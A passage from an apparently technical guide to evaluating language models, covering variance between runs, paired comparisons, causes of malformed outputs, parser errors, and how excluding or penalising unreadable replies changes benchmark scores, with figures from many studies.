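| Unlimited | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

With more than one run, the values in the last column are too small for drawing conclusions about questions of this kind and too large for drawing conclusions about these questions alone.

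The same problem arises when a benchmark contains groups of related questions. MGSM has 250 arithmetic problems, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When Miller allowed for the grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each reading passage, the standard error roughly tripled.

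### How much scores vary in practice

The worked example has an unusually large variance within questions, because all three chances are well away from 0 and 1. Real benchmarks can be quite different. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3, and the site's own judging program marked the results.

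From these 15,840 marks they calculated a "variance ceiling", 1 + W/B, which is the largest factor by which repeats can reduce the variance of a score. It would be 4 in the worked example, enough to halve the standard error. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the median was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. Even unlimited repeats would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

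The choice of questions was the larger source of uncertainty. With one run, a score near 50% on 99 questions has a standard error of 5 points. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models and compared each with the next, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate at the 95% level. Treating all five runs as separate questions would have hidden this, because it made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems.

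These figures need checking before they are applied to other tests. A temperature of 0.3 is lower than many evaluators use, and a higher one would probably make answers to the same question vary more. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty for the models would have a higher ceiling.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the instability between runs. They ran 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks, and did the same for ten reasoning strategies in a separate, fixed setup with GPT-4.1 Nano. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the top strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head comparisons between runs, so running each strategy once would fail to show the better one ahead about a quarter of the time. Results varied about as much at temperature zero.

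The researchers also divided the variation in individual marks among its possible sources. Tasks, systems, questions and the number of tokens used accounted for most of it. Differences between runs accounted for only 1.2% when they compared strategies and 0.6% when they compared models, but these figures capture only part of the effect of chance because they cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model gets a question right in one run and wrong in the next, that difference goes into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the total. Potatmitis and colleagues treat this remainder as somewhat puzzling, but much of it is probably the ordinary variation within questions that W measures.

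Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several answers, had the highest run-to-run variation of the ten strategies on the study's standardised measure. It averaged 0.23 across the six tasks, against 0.28 for a single chain of thought. Some of the tasks may not suit voting. One was to write a sonnet, and Wang and colleagues had noted that voting works only where answers come from a fixed set.

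Scores on tests of AI agents can vary much more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require software tools, all with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The standard deviation is a better measure of the variation than the range, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs.

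Even 5.4 points is more than independent chance on each task would normally produce. If every task had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.7 points. It would be smaller if some tasks were reliably easy or hard, as some surely are. Something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a faulty tool or service.

The marking also added variation, because a second language model wrote new criteria for each task in every run and then judged the result against them. Experts who checked one set of 95 results disagreed with 29 of the model's verdicts. The 18.9-point range therefore reflects the whole testing procedure and doesn't show how much the agent's own performance varied.

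Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, ran five models three times on the same eight contests from Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates competitors on the Elo scale. They found large changes in ratings between runs. MiniMax-M2 had an average rating of 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third. A gap of 349 points means that the stronger competitor should finish ahead 88% of the time. Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948.

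The rating scale magnifies small differences. In one hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points. The difference would look much smaller as a percentage of problems solved. With only a handful of problems per contest, three runs also give little evidence of how unusual such a swing is.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

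Most readers want to know which of two models is better, and that comparison can be more precise than either score. Both models usually answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so a benchmark that happens to contain many hard questions lowers both scores but changes the difference between them less. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores question by question and calculating the standard error of the differences. In one of his examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third without any extra model calls.

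*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' right-or-wrong marks using a version of McNemar's 1947 test. The test ignores questions that both models got right or both got wrong, and checks whether one model got more of the remaining questions right than chance would explain.

Suppose model A answers ten more of 200 questions correctly than model B, a lead of 5 percentage points. If A alone was right on 15 questions and B alone on 5, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If A alone was right on 55 and B alone on 45, the lead is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. Each model's published score could be the same in both cases, so a reader needs the per-question results to tell them apart.

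Kübler and colleagues developed the test to check if a compressed version of a model had become worse. The compressed and original versions agree on most questions, so the test could detect a real loss of accuracy as small as 0.3%. Two unrelated models disagree more often, so the test can detect only larger differences between them on the same benchmark.

Evaluators can also use Miller's formula to calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. Under his assumptions, and with no variation within questions, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires 969 questions. With one sampled answer per question and p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 3,900. Many of the benchmarks in this section have 200 questions or fewer.

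### More questions or more runs

If new questions are freely available, using a fixed number of calls on new questions always gives a more precise score than repeating questions. With M calls in total and K runs per question, an evaluator can test M/K questions, and the variance of the score is (BK + W)/M, which increases with K. In the worked example, 1,000 calls on 1,000 different questions give a standard error of 1.5 points, while 200 questions with five runs each give 2.2.

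But good questions are expensive. Somebody has to write them, check the answers and make sure that they aren't already in the training data. Zhou and colleagues include this cost in their calculation. The best number of runs is

√((W / B) × (cost of a new question / cost of a call))

On their benchmark, repeated runs are worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model call, and five runs are best when it costs about 88 times as much. A carefully written problem could easily cost more than that, since it can take an expert hours to write, while a short reply may cost a cent. Single runs become more attractive for long agent tasks, where one attempt costs several dollars.

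Evaluators often can't add questions because the benchmark is fixed. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions, and adding more would create a different test. Repeated runs are then the only way to reduce the error. Miller calculates that for a test of this size, under the same assumptions about difficulty, running each model ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. That is still not enough to separate models a few points apart. One recommendation is to do three or five runs where the budget allows, after a small trial to see whether they would help.

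If a model answers with a single letter and no working, an evaluator can sometimes avoid repeated runs. Miller suggests reading the probability that the model assigned to the correct letter, which gives p from a single call. He advises against lowering the temperature to achieve the same effect. Reading the probability requires a provider that reveals it, and doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering, since its letter depends on the working.

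One run is enough when the difference being measured is much larger than the standard error. Gemini scored 29.3% without help and 98.5% with the rule and the pitches, with standard errors of about 3 points and 1 point, so repeating the experiment would have been very unlikely to change its conclusion. One run can also be enough to estimate roughly how well a model does on a benchmark with several thousand independent questions, where the standard error is below 1 point.

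One answer per question isn't enough for ranking models that are a few points apart on a couple of hundred questions, or for agent tests with as much variation as LiveMCPBench. It also can't support a claim about a particular question, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right nine times out of ten.

A single run can't provide an estimate of W, so a second or third run is most useful for finding out how much the answers vary at all. Zhou and colleagues tested a small trial of this kind by using two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the variance ceiling on the other half. The predictions were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Using all five runs would have reduced the error only to 0.16, so most of the remaining error came from having so few problems.

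## What counts as a malformed output

A malformed output is a reply from which the parser can't extract an answer in the required form, whatever the cause. Whether a reply is malformed depends on the parser as well as the model. When Dwivedi and Soni switched parsers, the new one could read most of the replies the old one couldn't, with no new calls to the models. A count of malformed outputs is of little use until the evaluator sorts them by cause.

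### Six kinds of unreadable reply

The table shows invented replies to the earlier question about the passing car. The correct option is B, and the prompt requires a last line of the form "Answer: X".

| Case | Example reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer, wrong format | "The car was doing about 62 km/h, which is the second range." | The model chose B but never wrote the letter |
| Contradictory answers | "Both ranges fit. Answer: B. Answer: C." | The model gave two answers in the right format |
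| Truncation | "The pitch drops by 20 hertz, so the speed is 343 × 20 / 4" | The reply reached the output limit before the answer |
| Endless repetition | "It must be B or C. It must be B or C. It must be" | The model repeated one sentence until it reached the limit |
| Refusal | "I can't help with tracking vehicles." | The model declined the task |
| Empty reply | (no text) | The model stopped at once, or spent all its tokens on hidden reasoning |

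Contradictory answers are malformed only for a strict parser. One that takes the last "Answer:" line returns C here and records no problem.

Providers usually send a code with each reply that gives the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "end_turn" for a reply that ended naturally, "max_tokens" for one that reached the output limit, and "refusal" for one that the system declined to give. Of the cases above, only a refusal by the system has its own code. A clear answer in the wrong format and a pair of contradictory answers both end naturally, as a good reply does. Truncation and endless repetition both end at the limit, and an empty reply can end either way. An evaluator therefore has to look at the text to tell these cases apart. Truncation and repetition need different remedies, because a higher limit lets an unfinished calculation reach its answer, while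 a model stuck on one sentence will probably keep repeating it until it reaches the new limit.

Evaluators can easily truncate an answer by accident when a model's hidden reasoning counts toward the output limit. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, always reasons before it answers, and the company's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to leave room for that reasoning in the limit. An evaluator who allows only ten tokens because the answer is a single letter may get no visible text.

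When an API call fails, the server returns an error code instead of a model's reply, such as 429 when the evaluator has sent too many requests or 500 when the provider has a fault. Counting these errors together with malformed outputs hides how often the models themselves failed. The analysis of the very hard examination combined the two in its figure of 8.2% missing data.

### Refusals that arrive as successful responses

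Safety classifiers check requests to Claude Opus 5.5 and can decline them. When one does, the server returns code 200, which normally means success, with the stop reason "refusal". The example reply in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has no text and zero output tokens, and a separate field contains the policy area that caused the refusal.

A script that checks only for HTTP status 200 will pass a refusal's empty text to the parser and record it as malformed. The label fits the definition because no answer was available, but it groups a policy decision with formatting errors such as missing brackets. Anthropic warns that monitoring only API errors will also miss refusals.

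These refusals are more common on some questions than others. According to Anthropic, harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can also trigger the classifiers. A biology benchmark could therefore lose most of its questions on one sensitive topic and few on any other.

The evaluator's own prompt can be the cause too. One category of refusal covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in JSON output among the common triggers. Many evaluation prompts ask for such a field. A prompt that worked on an older model may thus cause refusals on a newer one that have nothing to do with the questions. (Asking for a short explanation of the answer is still acceptable.)

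A refusal can also come after the model has produced some text. Anthropic says to discard this partial text, but a parser that ignores the stop reason might find a letter in it and record that letter as the model's answer.

Other refusals are ordinary text, so the evaluator can recognise them only by reading them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version answered 97.6% of them and the June version only about 22%. In the paper's example, the June version's response calls the question subjective and adds that, as an AI, the model has no personal opinions.

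### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4's code

Some failures clearly come from the parser. Claude Opus 5.5 can begin a reply with an empty reasoning block and put the answer in a later block, so a script that reads only the first block will get an empty string from a good reply. Anthropic therefore tells developers to select blocks by type, not position. Other failures clearly come from the model, such as a reply that never reaches an answer. But people disagree about whether a model has failed when it gives a correct answer in a form the prompt told it not to use, as they did over another experiment in the same 2023 paper.

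Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy LeetCode programming problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers submitted each reply unchanged to the site's judging program. It accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's. The June version had started to put formatting marks before and after its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but they make the text invalid as a program.

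Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the test had not checked whether the code was correct, so the newer model's attempt to be helpful counted against it. They distinguished what a model can do (its capability) from how it responds to a particular prompt (its behaviour), and argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability.

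A revision of the paper from October 2023 includes the missing test. The researchers removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again.

| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The critics were right that the results show no decline in GPT-4's programming ability, though with only 50 problems, a rise from 26 solved to 35 is weak evidence that it had improved. Chen and colleagues still call the new behaviour a problem, which is also fair, since the model ignored an explicit instruction and any software that ran its replies directly would have stopped working. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting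 better or worse.

Formatting can also make the newer version look better by comparison. The paper includes a test in which GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through LangChain, a software framework that requires replies in a particular form. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version correctly worked out that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain couldn't parse the reply and returned an error message. One example isn't enough to determine how much of the rise came from formatting, but a score of 1.2% is hard to explain by lack of knowledge alone.

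### How parsers extract the wrong answer

An unreadable reply is visible in the results because it lowers coverage, the share of questions with a readable answer. If the parser extracts the wrong answer, coverage stays the same and the error looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. Every common type of parser can cause such errors.

The strictest type is exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the key. It seldom accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones, such as "B." with a full stop when the key is "B", or 0.333333 when the key is 1/3.

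Most parsers instead use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "the words 'Final answer:' followed by a number". Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined one that people use for MGSM, the set of 250 arithmetic problems in several languages. They asked eleven models each question once at default settings. The parser works as follows:

1. Find the word for "answer" in the language of the question and drop everything before it.
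2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last number.
4. Treat a full stop in it as a decimal point, and drop any zeros at the end of the decimals.

This works for English, but a French reply may write two thousand as "2.000", which step 4 turns into 2, or a price of 18 euros as "18,00", which step 2 turns into 1800. Both replies count as readable and wrong.

Parsing errors and faulty questions caused most of the gap between GPT-5's initial scores of 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which could be mistaken for weaker reasoning in French. Adjusting the parser to French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions, many of them mistranslated, added another 8.4. The final scores were 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English. The largest change was in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B went from 45.2% to 91.2% after both corrections. Peter and colleagues attribute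 the low initial score mainly to replies written in Bengali numerals, which the original parser didn't convert.

Many parsers also have fallback rules for when the first pattern finds nothing. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Math-Verify, a parser for mathematical answers from the AI platform Hugging Face, tries patterns in order from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first, and it returns the first match it can convert into a mathematical expression.

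Fallback rules raise coverage but also produce more wrong extractions. They are especially risky with truncated replies. If a model runs out of tokens while it is still comparing options, a rule that takes the last standalone letter returns whichever option the model mentioned last. Because the reply then counts as an answer, the evaluator doesn't find out that the output limit was too low.

A parser that is too rigid can do just as much damage. Hugging Face used to rank open models partly on 1,324 hard competition problems, and its old parser required each reply to end with one particular sentence. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company rescored all 3,751 models on the list with a new parser. On average, models gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models nearly tripled their scores, because they usually put answers in a box that the old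 parser couldn't read. The five solved examples in the prompt, which included the required sentence, had not been enough to teach those models the format.

In most of the failures that Hugging Face lists, the old parser extracted nothing from the reply. In one worse case, the model answered with the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 and the old parser returned 0, so the reply would count as a success when measuring coverage.

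The most flexible option is to have a second language model extract the answer from the reply. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared different methods of extracting multiple-choice answers with human judgement. Traditional methods often underestimated the models' performance, and language models used to extract answers made systematic errors.

How well such a reader works depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared several methods on 15 tasks, using a large model's verdicts as the reference. On a sample of 3,212 human annotations, people agreed with these verdicts 97.5% of the time. Depending on the task, regular expressions agreed with the reference on 67.0% to 94.4% of replies, and Gemma 3 12B on 81.1% to 99.7%. A small version of Qwen3 agreed on only 50.2% of MMLU replies, about the same as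 tossing a coin. JudgeLM 7B, which its developers had optimised for marking answers, agreed on just 18.9% of replies to one set of arithmetic problems. The researchers' own reader, a small model trained on about a million marked replies, did about as well as Gemma 3 12B with much less compute.

### How often replies are unreadable

*BERT-as-a-Judge* also reports some of the broadest measurements of parse failures. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 open models zero-shot, always taking the most likely token and allowing 2,048 tokens per reply. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Final answer:". Larger models generally produced fewer unreadable replies than smaller ones, and medium and large models often produced almost none on multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, however, Llama 3 70B produced unreadable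 replies more than 60% of the time and Qwen3 32B about 20%.

The researchers separated the accuracy each model lost because the parser found no answer from the accuracy it lost because an answer was found but wrongly marked. The table shows three cases, in percentage points.

| Model and task | No answer found | Answer found but wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, free-form mathematics | 29.0 | 1.4 |
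| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, questions about a passage | 0.0 | 28.7 |

Llama lost 29 points to unreadable replies, so fewer than half of those replies contained a correct answer, and the rest would have been wrong under any parser. The second row is more worrying for anyone who relies on coverage, because almost all of Qwen's replies were readable, yet its score was nearly 24 points too low. It fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The researchers say such losses often come from wordy answers that follow the required format but don't match the answer key.

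The output limit is another common cause of malformed outputs. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave 150 competition mathematics problems and 150 school science questions to three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, with one call for each combination of model, question and limit. They set the temperature to zero and turned off hidden reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of Qwen's 450 mathematics replies ran out of tokens before giving an answer, as did five of DeepSeek's 300. None of the 750 science replies did. Truncation accounted for 54 of the 59 unreadable replies at this limit, and the other five ended normally without a readable answer.

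When the researchers raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, none of its replies were cut off. Of the five that had been cut off before, three were now right and two wrong. Giving every model the same limit therefore puts models that write at length at a disadvantage.

Yang and Hou also checked the marking of the mathematics answers. When they used fixed rules to compare each answer with the key, DeepSeek scored 7.9 points below Qwen at the lower limit. Three other language models then reviewed replies that the rules might have wrongly rejected. After Yang and Hou accepted every answer that all three judged correct, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead.

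They warn that the review covered a larger share of DeepSeek's rejected replies than of Qwen's, so the reversal reflects which replies were reviewed as well as how they were marked. This is probably a minor limitation, because apart from truncated replies with no answer to correct, the review left out only four of Qwen's failures, which could have added at most 0.9 points. A more serious limitation is that nobody reviewed the mathematics answers that the rules had accepted, so the review could only raise scores.

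Formats that software must read directly cause more failures. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) asked seven small open models to extract information from 105 hospital notes in JSON, XML or YAML, three standard formats for structured data. They used an open prompt to request anything medically relevant and a targeted one to request only medications, symptoms or demographic details. The table shows the share of replies that a standard parser could read, as a range across the seven models.

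| Format | Open prompt | Targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 59.8% to 100% | 94.4% to 100% |
| XML | 39.3% to 61.7% | 81.6% to 98.4% |
| YAML | 23.4% to 52.3% | 75.1% to 97.8% |

With the open prompt, all of the JSON replies from Microsoft's Phi-4 were readable, but only 44.9% of its YAML replies were. Typical errors were badly formed lists and unquoted blood pressure values such as 128/68. In other replies the parser found no structured data, mostly because the model had repeated itself endlessly. These failures made up 2.4% of all failures with the open prompt and 45.5% with the targeted ones. Neveditsin and colleagues didn't check whether the extracted information was correct, so these figures measure only whether software could read the replies.

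A change in the share of replies that the parser can read can look like a change in ability. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) tested whether models can save money by answering in telegraphic language. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose by 35.3 points when it left out words such as articles and prepositions. But the parser found an answer in only 49% of its full-sentence replies, compared with 88% of the telegraphic ones. The researchers therefore don't count the gain as better reasoning. They accept a gain from shorter answers only if the parser could read at least 95% of the full-length replies.

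Truncation is a likely cause of the low figure, because the models had only 400 tokens for step-by-step reasoning in full sentences. But the extra readable replies might not explain the whole gain. They cover 39% of the questions, so about nine in ten of them would have to be correct to add 35.3 points.

The 95% rule doesn't catch wrong extractions. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when it received the full questions with a neutral system prompt. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. When the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored 96.9%. Adeyemi and colleagues mark results where the parser could extract an answer from fewer than 95% of replies, but they didn't mark the 19.1%. The parser apparently extracted an answer from nearly every reply, but most of those answers were probably not the ones the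 model had given.

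## Excluding malformed outputs or scoring them as wrong

Evaluators usually treat a malformed output in one of two ways. Marking it wrong and keeping the question in the total gives strict accuracy. Dropping the question and dividing by the remaining ones gives valid-only accuracy. Coverage links the two scores:

strict accuracy = valid-only accuracy × coverage

Both scores start from the same number of correct answers, and coverage is the ratio of their divisors. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

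| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 680 |
| Readable but wrong | 280 | 170 |
| Malformed | 20 | 150 |
| Coverage | 98.0% | 85.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Valid-only accuracy | 71.4% | 80.0% |

Model A leads by 2 points on strict accuracy, and model B leads by 8.6 on valid-only accuracy. Both calculations are correct. Strict accuracy is the chance that a question gets a correct answer that a program can read. Valid-only accuracy is the chance that an answer is correct, given that the program could read it.

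The difference can hide in published results. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, gave models a claim containing a number, along with a text of evidence, and asked whether the claim was true. In the hardest part of the test, they altered the number in a true claim to make it false, for example by changing an unemployment rate from "3.5%" to "six percent". They excluded every reply that didn't match a strict JSON format. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 73.96% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.91%, which looks like a tie. But about 3% of GPT's replies were unreadable, compared with about 14% of Gemini's. Multiplying by coverage gives strict scores of roughly 72% and 63%. (These are approximate, because the published failure rates are averages over several kinds of alteration.)

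### What each rule assumes about the missing answers

A malformed output usually doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question. Counting every malformed output as wrong gives the lowest possible score, and counting every one as right gives the highest. Model A's score therefore lies between 70% and 72%, and model B's between 68% and 83%. The ranges overlap, so these results don't establish which model can answer more of the questions correctly.

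Valid-only accuracy lies inside the range. An evaluator who excludes malformed outputs is always assuming that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the others, though exclusion can look neutral because the evaluator hasn't made up any answers. Model B's 80% is right only if the model would have correctly answered 120 of the 150 questions with malformed outputs.

Evaluators can also give malformed outputs the credit that random guessing would earn. With four answer options, this adds 5 correct answers to model A's total and 37.5 to model B's, for scores of 70.5% and 71.8%, which puts B ahead. If both models would have answered the same share r of their malformed questions correctly, their scores are equal when 700 + 20r = 680 + 150r, or r = 15.4%. This break-even rate is often more useful than either score, because readers can judge whether it is plausible.

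In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, Li and Huang (2026) tested six models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, using 2,492 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They marked malformed outputs wrong and also published the scores with those outputs excluded. The table shows the top three models. The chance-credit column is calculated from the published figures.

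| Model | Malformed | Marked wrong | Credited at 25% | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 4.98% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.24% | 75.1% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 5.98% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 79.6% |

The three rules rank the models in three different orders. The order of Kimi and Qwen means little, since they are less than a point apart under every rule. On an earlier set of 3,000 questions, Li and Huang found no significant difference among the top three when they marked malformed outputs wrong. The change in GLM's position matters more, because GLM is level with the other two under one rule and more than 4 points behind them under another. Qwen would need only six correct answers among its 149 malformed outputs to catch up with GLM, and guessing would produce about 37.

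*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) applied four scoring rules to the same replies. Eight models answered 980 science and mathematics questions about pictures, in English and in machine translations into six Indian languages. Three are Indo-Aryan, including Hindi, and three are Dravidian, including Tamil. When malformed outputs were marked wrong, every model lost more accuracy in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. The table shows this extra loss for five of the models, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model lost more in the Indo-Aryan languages.

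| Model | Marked wrong | Counted as right | Credited at chance | Excluded | Share malformed, Dravidian | Share malformed, Indo-Aryan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B | 13.2 | −19.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 21.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4.6 | −1.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 29.6% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 17.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 2.4 | −3.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 17.0% | 11.1% |
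| Gemma 3-27B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.8% | 6.1% |

About two-thirds of Aya-Vision's 13.2 points depends on the scoring rule. Some of its malformed outputs may have contained correct answers, because the parser didn't recognise option letters in Indian scripts. The gap would disappear if 41% of the malformed outputs contained a correct answer, but this seems unlikely given the readable replies. In Telugu, Aya-Vision had a strict accuracy of 11.6% and a coverage of 41.1%, so its valid-only accuracy was about 28%. Swastik R uses a chance rate of 28.4%, so the model's readable answers in Telugu were apparently no better than guesses.

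Excluding malformed outputs widens the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, because this model had slightly more of them in the Indo-Aryan languages. Exclusion therefore doesn't always reduce the difference between groups.

The scoring rule also affects what the study can conclude about the pictures. Removing them lowered the strict accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 15.5 points in English and by 4.9 to 9.7 points in the Indian languages. The larger drop may not mean that the model made better use of pictures in English, because about a quarter of its English replies were unreadable when the picture was missing. A similar share contained a phrase such as "I don't" or "cannot", and declining to answer a question about a missing picture is arguably the right response. Among readable answers, the English drop was 7.3 points, which is within the range for the Indian languages.

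Bounds also work for measures other than accuracy. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's yes-or-no verdict on an item, such as a piece of code, changes after a series of earlier verdicts in the same conversation. Temkit asked for each verdict ten times and measured the share of replies that gave a particular answer, so excluding an unreadable reply changes the divisor. Temkit excluded 7.09% of all replies, mostly from two of the twelve models, and found an average effect of −0.17 standard deviations.

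Temkit then gave every unreadable reply the verdict that would shrink the effect the most, which reduced it to −0.025. The opposite choice increased it to −0.32. The effect stays negative in both cases, but only barely in the first. It is a shift of only about five percentage points, so 7% of replies can almost cancel it. Temkit advises readers to treat the published figure of −0.17 as the optimistic end of this range, although it is close to the middle. Both ends are unlikely, since each requires every unreadable reply to shift the result in the same direction.

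### Are the unreadable replies a random sample?

Exclusion gives the right score, on average, if the readable replies are a fair sample of all the replies. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- **Missing completely at random.** Whether a reply is malformed has nothing to do with the question or the answer, as when a faulty connection garbles every fiftieth reply. Valid-only accuracy is then right on average.
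- **Missing at random.** Malformed outputs are more common in some groups of questions, such as one subject or language, but within each group they have nothing to do with whether the model would have been right. An evaluator can correct for this by calculating valid-only accuracy for each group and weighting the groups by their share of all the questions.
- **Missing not at random.** Even within a group, malformed outputs are more (or less) common on questions that the model would have got wrong. The readable replies can't reveal how large the resulting error is, so reweighting doesn't remove it, but the bounds still hold.

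A test with two questions shows how excluding malformed outputs can inflate accuracy. The model always gives a readable answer to the easy question and is right with probability 0.9. On the hard one, it gives a readable answer half the time and a readable, correct answer with probability 0.1. Scoring malformed outputs as wrong gives an expected strict accuracy of (0.9 + 0.1) / 2, or 0.50. Excluding them gives a valid-only accuracy that tends to 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67, over many runs, because the model averages 1.5 readable answers per run, of which 1.0 is correct.

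The model's readable answers to the hard question are right 20% of the time. If both questions counted equally, the average accuracy of readable answers would be (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.55. The rest of the increase occurs because the easy question supplies two-thirds of the readable answers and so gets two-thirds of the weight in the score.

A model's valid-only accuracy can therefore rise when the model gets worse. Suppose its answers to the easy question are always readable and are correct 90% of the time, but its answers to the hard question become readable only 10% of the time, and readable and correct only 2% of the time. Strict accuracy falls to 0.46, but valid-only accuracy rises to 0.92 / 1.1, or about 0.84. Exclusion also means that models are scored on different sets of questions, because different models produce malformed outputs on different questions.

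In the Bazi test, 258 of the 306 malformed outputs were replies to questions about individual cases, on which every model scored lower than on questions about the rules. Excluding them therefore made the test easier. If the two kinds of question keep their original weights, Qwen scores about 79.2% and Kimi about 79.0%, roughly half a point less than with simple exclusion. This correction assumes that the malformed outputs are a fair sample within each kind of question. That is doubtful for the cases, because average accuracy ranged from 37% on questions about careers to 85% on questions about periods of luck. Every model did better on the rules than on the cases whether malformed outputs were excluded or scored as wrong. With malformed outputs excluded, the gap was at least 16.6 points.

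Aarnes and Setty report a much larger effect. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on Spanish claims, including 717 that an altered number had made false. Only 175 of its replies to those 717 claims were readable, and 129 of those were correct. The model's score is 73.71% if the 542 unreadable replies are excluded and 17.99% if they are marked wrong.

The share of unreadable replies varied by type of claim. It was 75.6% for altered claims, 63.3% for claims that were true and stayed true, and 42.5% for claims that had been false from the start. The model was also most accurate on that last group, with 97.4% of its readable answers correct. Across all 16,460 Spanish claims, its score was 96.4% with unreadable replies excluded and 53.3% with them marked wrong.

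Aarnes and Setty write that the true value for the altered claims lies between 17.99% and 73.71%. This is correct only if the model would have done no better on the unreadable replies than on the readable ones. Without that assumption, the upper bound is 93.6%. Their main conclusion holds with either upper bound, because the model scored 97.07%, with no unreadable replies, after they trained it on altered claims. The original model could not have scored that high, however its unreadable replies were counted.

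The results for AVeriTeC, a set of English-language claims, are less clear. The table compares the original model with the trained one on 750 claims.

| How the researchers treated unreadable replies | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded them for each model separately | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Used only the 469 claims that both models answered | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| Marked them wrong | 59.6% | 93.2% |

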